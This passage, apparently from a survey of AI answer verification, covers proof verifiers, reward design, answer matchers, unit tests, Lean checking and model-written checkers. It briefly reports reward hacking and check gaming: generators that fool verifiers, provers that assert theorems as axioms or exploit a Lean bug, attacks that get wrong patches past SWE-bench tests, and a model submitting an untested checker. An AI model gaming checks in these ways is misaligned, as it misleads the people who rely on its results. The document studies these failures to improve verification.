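| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
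|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for falsely claiming success, but a far higher one for a correct proof. Its best strategy is to look for faults, fix them, and report any that remain. These incentives hold only while the verifier is right, since the generator can also get the full reward if the verifier mistakes a bad but convincing proof for a correct one.

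As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. Experts labelled these at first, with the verifier's critiques as a guide. This showed the team that confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, which is a generation–verification gap within checking itself. They used it to automate the labelling:

- The verifier writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
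- The meta-verifier examines each critique that reports a fault, several times, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the fault is real.
- If enough of the critiques with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
- If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a 1.
- In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

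### A proof that passes 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the finished model starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, selects eight critiques of each, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof in response to each selected critique. This produces 512 new proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds. The process stops early if a proof passes all 64 critiques.

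Repeated checks are good at catching faults that the verifier detects only some of the time. If it detects a fault in 10% of checks, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 checks miss it is about 0.1%. For a fault it detects in only 1% of checks, that chance is 53%, and a fault it never detects always gets through.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates on which the best human score was 90. It fully solved 11 of the 12 problems and made minor errors on the other. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results were striking in 2025, but AI can now prove results beyond competition problems.

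The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. Shao and colleagues don't report how often a wrong proof passes all 64 checks, and a user would need that rate to trust the rule on a new problem.

The same model wrote and checked the proofs in this search. Self-verification gave the smallest gains in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it probably worked better here because the model had been trained with expert scores to find faults in proofs. The experiments did not test whether a separate verifier with the same training would do even better.

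### Checking long chains of thought

A reasoning model's chain of thought is harder to label than a finished proof, because it can contain mistakes that the model later corrects. If a process verifier penalised an abandoned guess in a zebra puzzle, it would reject a good solution. The chain may also take experts too long to read.

The OPV verifier deals with this by checking a summary. Another model first writes the summary, keeping the steps that lead to the answer and removing dead ends and repeated calculations. OPV then writes a critique and identifies the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. It doesn't judge the steps after an error, because they depend on it.

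A summary can leave out something important. Experts reviewed 50 flagged solutions from the large training set and found that six were correct. In two of those six, the summary had a gap that the original reasoning did not.

Wu and colleagues had experts label mainly solutions that were difficult for the current version of their verifier, OPV. To find these, they ran OPV several times on every solution in each round and looked for disagreement. For example, if three of eight checks placed the error at step 4, three placed it at step 6 and two found no error, the solution was a good candidate for an expert. The team also included some solutions on which the checks agreed, in case OPV was confidently wrong. Over several rounds, experts labelled more than 40,000 solutions.

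The experts gave only the first wrong step and a short explanation, so the team still needed full critiques for training. They sampled these from OPV and other strong models, kept the ones that named the same step as the expert, and fine-tuned OPV on them. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

- −1 if OPV is wrong about whether the solution contains an error;
- *λ*^*d* otherwise, where *d* is the distance in steps between OPV's answer and the expert's, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1.

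With *λ* = 0.5, for example, naming the exact step earns 1, missing by one step earns 0.5, and missing by two earns 0.25. As in the first version of DeepSeek's verifier, the reward does not depend on the explanation. But an invented fault is less likely to earn full reward here, because the verifier would have to place it at the right step.

On 2,200 solutions held back for testing, OPV detected errors with an F1 of 83.1. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3, and the 32-billion-parameter model OPV started from scored 75.5. OPV's judgments were exactly right, including the location of any error, for 72% of solutions, compared with 61% for Qwen3-Max-Preview. The test solutions came from the same labelling project as OPV's training data, which probably helped OPV. On ProcessBench, an older test with simpler errors, Qwen3-Max-Preview was better than OPV at locating the error.

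OPV also improved the choice of answers on the 2025 AIME. It checked each of 64 solutions 64 times, or 4,096 critiques per problem, and each solution's vote was weighted by the share of checks it passed. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.2% for a single attempt to 73.3%. Most of the gain came from sampling many solutions, since an ordinary majority vote over the same solutions was only 6.7 points lower.

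Stronger generators gained less. With eight solutions and 16 checks of each, gpt-oss-120b scored 96.7%, up from 93.3% with an ordinary vote. Perfect selection from those solutions would also have scored 96.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is one problem.

### Finer scores without training

A developer can also get better verdicts from an existing model by changing how it scores. An ordinary judge reads an answer and outputs one score, such as 4 out of 5. Many answers get the same score, as Landesberg found with GPT-5. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that an ordinary judge gave two attempts at the same Terminal-Bench command-line task equal scores 27% of the time.

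A judge model's single score leaves out some of the model's information. Before it writes the score, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Suppose it gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 55% chance of a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 15% chance of a 3. If the model reports the most likely score, both attempts get a 5. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.6 and 4.4, so the first attempt ranks higher.

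The method of Kwok and colleagues, from July 2026, uses these averages and requires no training. It also repeats each evaluation and splits the question of whether the attempt succeeded into separate criteria. For command-line tasks, the criteria were whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. The full score for an attempt *τ* at a task *x* is

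*R*(*x*, *τ*) = (1 ÷ *CK*) × Σ_*c* Σ_*k* Σ_*g* *p*(*v_g* | *x*, *c*, *τ*) × *φ*(*v_g*)

Here *C* is the number of criteria, *K* is the number of repeats, and *v_g* is the token for one level on the scoring scale. The model assigns that token a probability *p*, and *φ* is the token's numerical value. The method multiplies each possible score by its probability, adds up the results, and averages these sums over all repeats and criteria.

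To test the parts separately, the team measured *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often the method scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task. Guessing would give 50%. Using a finer scoring scale, with up to 20 levels, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Single criteria gave 75.2–76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. The gains seem to overlap, since all three changes lead to nearly the same accuracy.

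Two attempts at the same task show both the benefit and its limits. Each agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other gave up on the original query and tested its solution on an altered copy of the database, and the solution failed. The table gives the results of 100 evaluations by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

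| Scoring method | Right attempt scored higher | Tie | Wrong attempt scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge was right whenever it picked a winner, but it usually returned a tie. Breaking those ties at random would give the right result about 56 times, so averaging over 20 levels is a real improvement. But averaging also turns many ties into wrong verdicts, which matters if a tie would have prompted someone to look more closely.

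Comparing every pair of attempts takes much more compute as the number of attempts grows. Kwok and colleagues therefore start by arranging the attempts in a random ring and comparing neighbours. Each attempt is shown once first and once second, which cancels out any bias toward one position. They then compare all the attempts only with the leaders from that round. In a test with 20 attempts per task, comparing every pair raised accuracy from 52.6% for a single attempt to 67.4%. Using five leaders gave 66.3% with about half as many comparisons.

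In the main Terminal-Bench experiment, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them. The verifier raised the success rate from 83.1% for GPT-5.5 alone to 86.5%, which is about three more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Perfect selection among the same five attempts would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved 3.4 of the nine percentage points of possible improvement. Kwok and colleagues also report 98.9% for perfect selection, but that figure pools attempts from every system on the benchmark's leaderboard.

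The gain was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, where the verifier chose among attempts by three different models. Its choices scored 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best single model. A perfect selector would have scored 84.4%.

The method can also compete with trained verifiers. It correctly identified which of two robot videos showed more progress on a task 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best verifier trained on robot data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the method used a model with 35 billion parameters and the trained verifier had 8 billion. But the same larger model reached only 70.8% as an ordinary judge, so the scoring method made a large difference.

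The main practical obstacle is that the method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which the providers of several leading models don't make available. Kwok and colleagues suggest having one of these models write the reasoning, then having an open model read it and supply the probabilities. They say this recovers most of the gain.

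## What can rule-based checks and formal proofs establish?

A rule-based check can establish with near certainty that an answer meets a programmed condition. Its usefulness depends on how well that condition matches the task. Programs that compare maths answers rarely accept a wrong one but reject roughly 7–14% of right ones. Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts a faulty proof, but the theorem it checks may not be the one people had in mind.

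### Answer matchers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a solution, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. A pass shows that the two are equal under the matcher's rules, but the solution's reasoning or the reference answer may still be wrong.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They checked the matchers against GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer agreed with the reference. These judgments closely matched those of human annotators. The matchers' precision was at least 99% on four collections of maths problems. The table shows their true positive rates.

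| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Verl's matcher mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret formulas. Even matchers that interpret formulas miss some equivalent answers. One rejected solution gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another gave *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 where the reference used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from *n*, which is the same quantity. Science answers vary more in form, so matchers wrongly reject more of them.

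The matchers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, which tend to have more complicated answers. A benchmark scored this way can therefore understate the best models' progress.

A rejection is much weaker evidence than a pass. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and a matcher accepts 90% of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the matcher rejects all 20 wrong ones and eight of the 80 right ones, so 29% of the rejected answers are right. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% were right.

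One remedy is to have a language model recheck only the answers that the rule-based check rejects. On Skywork-OR1, adding a small model trained for this task raised the Hugging Face matcher's true positive rate from 88% to 98%, while precision fell from 99% to 98%. However, a generator trained against such a model may learn to produce wrong answers that the model accepts.

### Full stops and off-by-one errors

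Small choices in a matcher's code make a large difference. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must therefore be a mistake, so nobody has to judge it. She scored four matchers, each only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

The four matchers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures are from one library, Math-Verify, run with different settings, and the two versions disagreed on half of the pairs. With default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures, and it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The matcher that scored 87.3% made no wrong judgments on the rewrites, but it crashed on the other 12.7%.

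Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so these percentages are not error rates for real use. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%.

The matcher that crashed also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, a tolerance that makes sense for a physical measurement but not for a counting problem. It rejects 5,001 when the reference answer is 5,000, a 0.02% difference, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The other three matchers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

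### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass shows that the program works on that input. Suppose a model is asked for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and it writes one that starts from 0 and switches to any larger number it finds. The function passes every test with positive numbers, but given −3 and −1, it returns 0 instead of −1.

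More tests expose more of these errors. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave the HumanEval exercises about 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19–29%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer set had also rejected some correct programs.

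Tests for real software can be weak too. Rajan (2026) used an automated attacker to look for repairs that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. Ordinary mistakes presumably get through less often than deliberate attacks.

### Constraint and arithmetic checks

Some answers, like the Sudoku grid, can be checked directly, without a reference answer or sample inputs. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. A program can check that a proposed arrangement has 2,112 tiles, that none overlap, and that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Passing this check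 proves that 2,112 tiles are enough, but showing that 2,111 are too few requires a separate proof.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores the written proof and the construction separately for 50 olympiad problems. A language model grades the proof, and a Python program tests the construction. The program catches errors that a reader of the proof can miss. When the grader rated a proof highly but the construction failed, the proof often had a hidden gap, such as claiming that an arrangement exists without fully describing it.

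Arithmetic checks work the same way. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity, and the net income on its income statement must match the figure on its cash flow statement. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) compared language models with a program that checks 15 such relationships. He took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made altered versions in which one number was wrong by 0.5–20%. The table shows results on the same 105 sets of accounts.

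| Checker | Clean accounts accepted (of 43) | Altered accounts caught (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 43 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 11 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 0 | 62 |

The program's rejections were always right, but it accepted nearly half of the altered accounts, so a pass only about doubled the odds that the accounts were clean. It caught even tiny errors in the relationships it checked but missed huge ones elsewhere. It never rejected clean accounts partly because Panda constructed them to satisfy its 15 rules exactly. When he extended the program to 30 rules, it caught every error but also rejected every clean set of accounts.

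The extra rules failed because the simplified accounts left out some lines. Most of the language models also mistook these omissions for errors. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the accounts didn't list Cisco's other current assets. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 similarly flagged real but harmless discrepancies.

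Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest that a model can catch as many errors as 30 rules while raising as few false alarms as 15, although part of its score came from a flaw in the test. Some altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals, such as $534.66 million among whole millions. When the figures were rounded, the model caught 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. All the models received the same prompt, a checklist of simplified relationships that may have encouraged false alarms. The newer models that rejected everything might therefore do much better with different instructions.

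### Testing an answer against written policy

Companies also want to check answers against rules written in ordinary language, such as a travel or refund policy. A logic engine can do this once the rules are translated into a formal language. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, are a commercial example.

Suppose a policy says that staff may fly business class on flights longer than eight hours if their manager approves. A language model turns this into a rule with three variables:

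business class allowed = (hours > 8) and (manager approved)

An employee asks about an 11-hour flight to Tokyo, and the generator answers that business class is fine. A language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, with hours = 11 and business class allowed = true. The engine looks for a case that fits the rule and the known facts but makes the answer false. It finds one, in which the manager has not given approval, so the answer does not follow from the policy. If the employee had mentioned the manager's approval, no such case would exist, and the answer would pass. If the flight took five hours, the answer would contradict the policy.

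A pass proves that the translated answer follows from the translated policy. The engine's reasoning is exact, so most errors should come from the translations. If the model writes "or" instead of "and" when translating the policy, the engine will correctly prove that every 11-hour flight qualifies. The policy may also be unclear about whether the eight hours include a stopover, and the employee may have the flight time wrong.

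Similar systems in mathematics suggest how much accuracy can be lost in translation. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, even though its proof checker is about as reliable as software gets. A policy checker's measured accuracy also depends on the documents and questions in the test, so a company would need to test the translation of its own policy.

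### Proof checkers and the specification problem

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. An accepted proof covers every case the theorem describes, unlike a unit test, which checks one input.

The kernel does not know what the theorem is for. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Someone had translated each problem from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and the translation could go wrong in several ways:

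- It could omit part of the task. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version has only the inequality.
- It could include cases that the problem excludes. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a statement about "positive integers" needs an explicit condition.
- It could use an operation that means something different in Lean. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines 2/0 as 0 too.
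- It could contain assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

A checker can only test what someone wrote down, which may differ from what they meant. This is called the *specification problem*. Some mistakes in the written version make a problem easier and raise provers' scores, while others make it impossible to solve and lower them.

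The original problem can be wrong as well. One problem states that the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1, this gives *x* = 2, *u* = 1 and *y* = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The problem had *x* and *u* the wrong way round, and swapping them gives *x* = 1, *u* = 2 and *y* = 4, which makes both sides 16. No sound prover can prove a faithful translation of the original version.

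Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the program certified a defect, such as a theorem with a counterexample. The other warnings need a person's judgment, and the versions overlap, so the counts don't give an error rate.

The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20 let one command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal checks. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on this bug. Provers can also add the desired theorem as an axiom instead of proving it, or use a command that relies on Lean's much larger compiler as well as the kernel. The Lean community has since released a stricter tool, comparator, that allows only a conservative set of axioms and blocks risky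 commands.

### What Lean settled in October 2026

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that when waves come to a sharp focus, the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both, according to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026).

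The Lean check settled whether the argument has a gap, which might take specialists months with an ordinary proof of this difficulty. People still had to read the formal theorem and the definitions it uses to confirm that they express Sogge's conjecture. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the field.

People also had to work out why the proof works. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Another result in the release, also checked in Lean, disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations must be. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are leading the work on that proof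 with Ryan Williams.

Mathematicians already treat a Lean check as strong evidence. OpenAI's models solved a problem in quantum computing that Henry Yuen had left open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to need some time to digest it. He found OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

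A Lean check covers only the theorems in the Lean files, which may be fewer than those in the accompanying paper. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one. OpenAI's six papers also make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the checked theorem does not cover them.

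The specification problem is smaller when experts have already agreed on an exact statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them resolves the problem. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D. Writing and checking the Lean version took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, so formal checking now takes little time compared with the human reading that follows.

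### Checkers written by models

Developers can ask a model to write the condition that a rule-based check tests. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the instructions for 222 tasks and had them write a checking program for each. The tasks involved calling software functions, changing records in simulated services and repairing code. The researchers then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attacks.

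All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Each model's programs rejected, on average, between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, with its programs rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. Programs that checked function calls accepted 79% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40% for code repairs and 28% for changes to records.

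Most of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker for a bank's customer-service task. Its list of allowed operations left out a permitted read-only query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried to test the checker on its own solution, but the test failed because the model had run out of test runs. It submitted the checker anyway.

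A developer who tests a checker only with bad solutions won't notice if it rejects everything. Running it on one solution known to be valid would expose this fault, as with the test suites that Qwen models wrote. Yin and colleagues also recommend trying other valid solutions, since a checker may accept only the one its author had in mind.

Longer reasoning barely helped. Increasing GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high raised its overall score by 0.5 points in one agent set-up and lowered it by 1.3 in another, on a scale where 0 is no better than accepting everything and 100 is perfect. Checkers for code repairs improved, but those for changes to records got worse. In the first set-up, the agent used up its 20 test runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with four at low effort.

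Checkers that came with existing benchmarks also had faults, which forced the researchers to discard 45 of 267 tasks before the experiment. In 35 of the discarded tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

Examples of right and wrong answers can help a model write a better checker. *AutoPyVerifier*, by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), starts with several small sets of Python functions written by a language model. In each of 20 rounds, the system picks a promising set and shows the model some wrong answers that the set accepted and right answers that it rejected. The model diagnoses the faults and writes up to three revised versions. The search favours accurate sets with few functions, and the final sets had one to six.

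The gains varied widely. On a test of multi-step function calls, revision raised the F1 of GPT-5.4's checkers from 30 to 85 at predicting which of GPT-4.1's answers were right. On answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same checkers stayed at 50, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers rose from 24 to 74. The Flash-Lite answers are the fairer test, because the scores on GPT-4.1's answers appear to come from the examples that guided the search. In the best case, a model's accuracy rose by 17.0 percentage points when it could use the finished checkers as a tool while answering.

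Models can write reliable checkers when the condition to be checked is precise. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that test proposed counterexamples to statements in algebra and number theory. A researcher with graduate training independently judged 177 proposals and traced no error to a checker, so the true error rate on such proposals is probably below about 2%. A counterexample only has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions and violate its conclusion, so the model has far less room to invent requirements than when it writes a checker for a customer-service task.

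## At equal computing cost, is it better to check or to think longer?

In most tests that used equal compute, making a longer attempt or taking a majority vote worked at least as well as having a language model write out checks. Checking does better when the verifier needs far less compute than the generator, and on hard problems when the compute budget is very large. It also helps agents choose among several attempts at a long task, although the tests that show this did not equalize compute. Nearly all of the equal-compute evidence comes from small open-weight models, so it is only a rough guide to the strongest models of 2026.

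### Counting the cost of a check

Suppose one system samples 16 solutions to a problem and takes a vote. Another samples four, checks each of them 32 times and returns the best. If the two are equally accurate, the second looks four times as efficient on a chart that counts only solutions, because the chart leaves out the 128 checks that system also generated.

Singhi and colleagues put both kinds of system on one scale. A model with *P* parameters performs about 2*P* arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution has *T* tokens and a check has λ times as many, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each take 2*PTS*(1 + λ*V*) operations. The same model does the solving and the checking, so *P* and *T* are the same for both systems. Measured in unchecked solutions, that leaves

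cost = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

A vote has no checks, so it uses *S* units of compute. The fine-tuned verifier could write twice as many tokens as the generator, which makes λ = 2. With 32 checks, one solution then takes as much compute as 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 unchecked ones. The system with four checked solutions uses 260 units, and the vote uses 16.

The formula leaves out the computing that the verifier uses to read the problem and the solution, so it slightly flatters checking.

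### Critiques against votes

With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched a majority vote while using a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues included the computing used for the checks, the verifier needed eight times as much computing as the vote to match it on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. The table gives their results for other models and tests. The verifier in the first three rows was trained to write critiques, while the others were only prompted.

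| Model | Test | Computing needed to match the vote | Gain over the vote | Computing needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

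At equal computing cost, checking solutions with a verifier beats taking a vote among them only at large budgets, because the vote stops improving. On MATH, the vote levelled off at about 128 solutions. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, the verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher than the vote's in relative terms.

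The smaller gains are uncertain. Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, so each gain for the 70-billion-parameter model amounts to about two problems.

They also worked out how to divide a computing budget between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.39. At ten times the budget, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

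None of this tests extended reasoning. Voting divides the computing among separate attempts, so it lacks the backtracking that a longer chain of thought allows. Singhi and colleagues deliberately left out methods that refine a single solution. Their results show that extra attempts are often a better use of computing than critiques, but they don't show whether a longer first attempt would also be better than critiques.

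Voting over separate reasoning chains may be a weak baseline. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared it with using fewer chains that each built on earlier attempts. At equal token budgets, building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations, across five open models and three tests.

### Scorers that cost almost nothing

The formula punishes written critiques because writing is slow and expensive. A discriminative verifier avoids that cost, because it outputs only a score.

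Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters to judge solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. To shorten the scorer's input, they gave it only the final write-up of each solution, without the chain of thought. Sampling 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025 took 24 minutes on one chip, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. A generative verifier with 32 billion parameters took 57 minutes to check all 32 solutions twice. Scoring the solutions added 2% to the arithmetic operations used to generate them.

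On its own, though, the scorer was worse than a vote on most tests, because it gave some wrong solutions very high scores. Combining scores with votes fixed this. Suppose five runs on the apple problem end in 9, 29, 9, 3 and 9. The scorer gives each 9 a score of 0.6, the 3 a score of 0.1, and the 29 a mistaken 0.75. Best-of-N returns 29. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Here 9 gets 1.8 and 29 gets 0.75, so the weighted vote returns 9.

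The other combination takes the average score of each answer and subtracts a penalty for rare answers. If *n* of the *N* solutions give an answer, then

value = average score − 0.5 × ln *N* ÷ (*n* + 1)

In the example, 9 wins by 0.40 to 0.35. The next table shows the accuracy of each method with 32 solutions per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
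| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The combined methods beat the vote on AIME 2025 by up to 5.1 percentage points, or about one and a half of the 30 problems, depending on the number of solutions sampled. The published error margins account for random variation in the sampled solutions but not for the choice of problems, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gain on GPQA is more reassuring because the scorer was trained only on mathematics.

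Montgomery and colleagues also report that the scorer led generative verification by 15.3 points at equal running time, but that comparison allowed each method 13.8 minutes. By their timings, this is enough for 16 solutions with scores, or for one or two with written checks. The lead fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, when the generative system had time for four solutions, and generative verification overtook the scorer at about 22 minutes.

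The scorer's advantage held when the generator reasoned for longer. Montgomery and colleagues cut off the generator's reasoning at various lengths up to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with the length, and the combined methods beat the vote at every length. A developer can therefore lengthen the reasoning first and later add a scorer that takes little compute.

A scorer adds little computing only if it is small compared with the generator. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) pairs a 3-billion-parameter generator with scoring models built from a 7-billion-parameter model. By the paper's estimate, the pair uses as much computing per token as a single 11-billion-parameter model, nearly four times as much as the generator alone.

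### A check or a longer first attempt

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) directly compares checking with longer reasoning on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In one version, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens and then use up to 4,096 more in a second call to check its answer. In the other, it could use up to 8,192 tokens in a single call.

The model checked its own answers by following detailed instructions. It had to run at least two tests suited to the problem, such as putting the answer back into the equations, checking its units or solving the problem another way. It had to keep the answer if every test passed and repair it otherwise. In the selective version, a separate classifier with 1.7 billion parameters predicted from each first attempt whether a check would fix it, and the system checked only the attempts for which the classifier predicted a fix.

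The token counts below are averages per problem and include everything the model read and wrote.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| MATH500 | Short attempt, always continue | 72.0% | 8,007 | 3.6% |
| MATH500 | Short attempt, always check | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH500 | Short attempt, selective check | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
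| MATH500 | Long attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |
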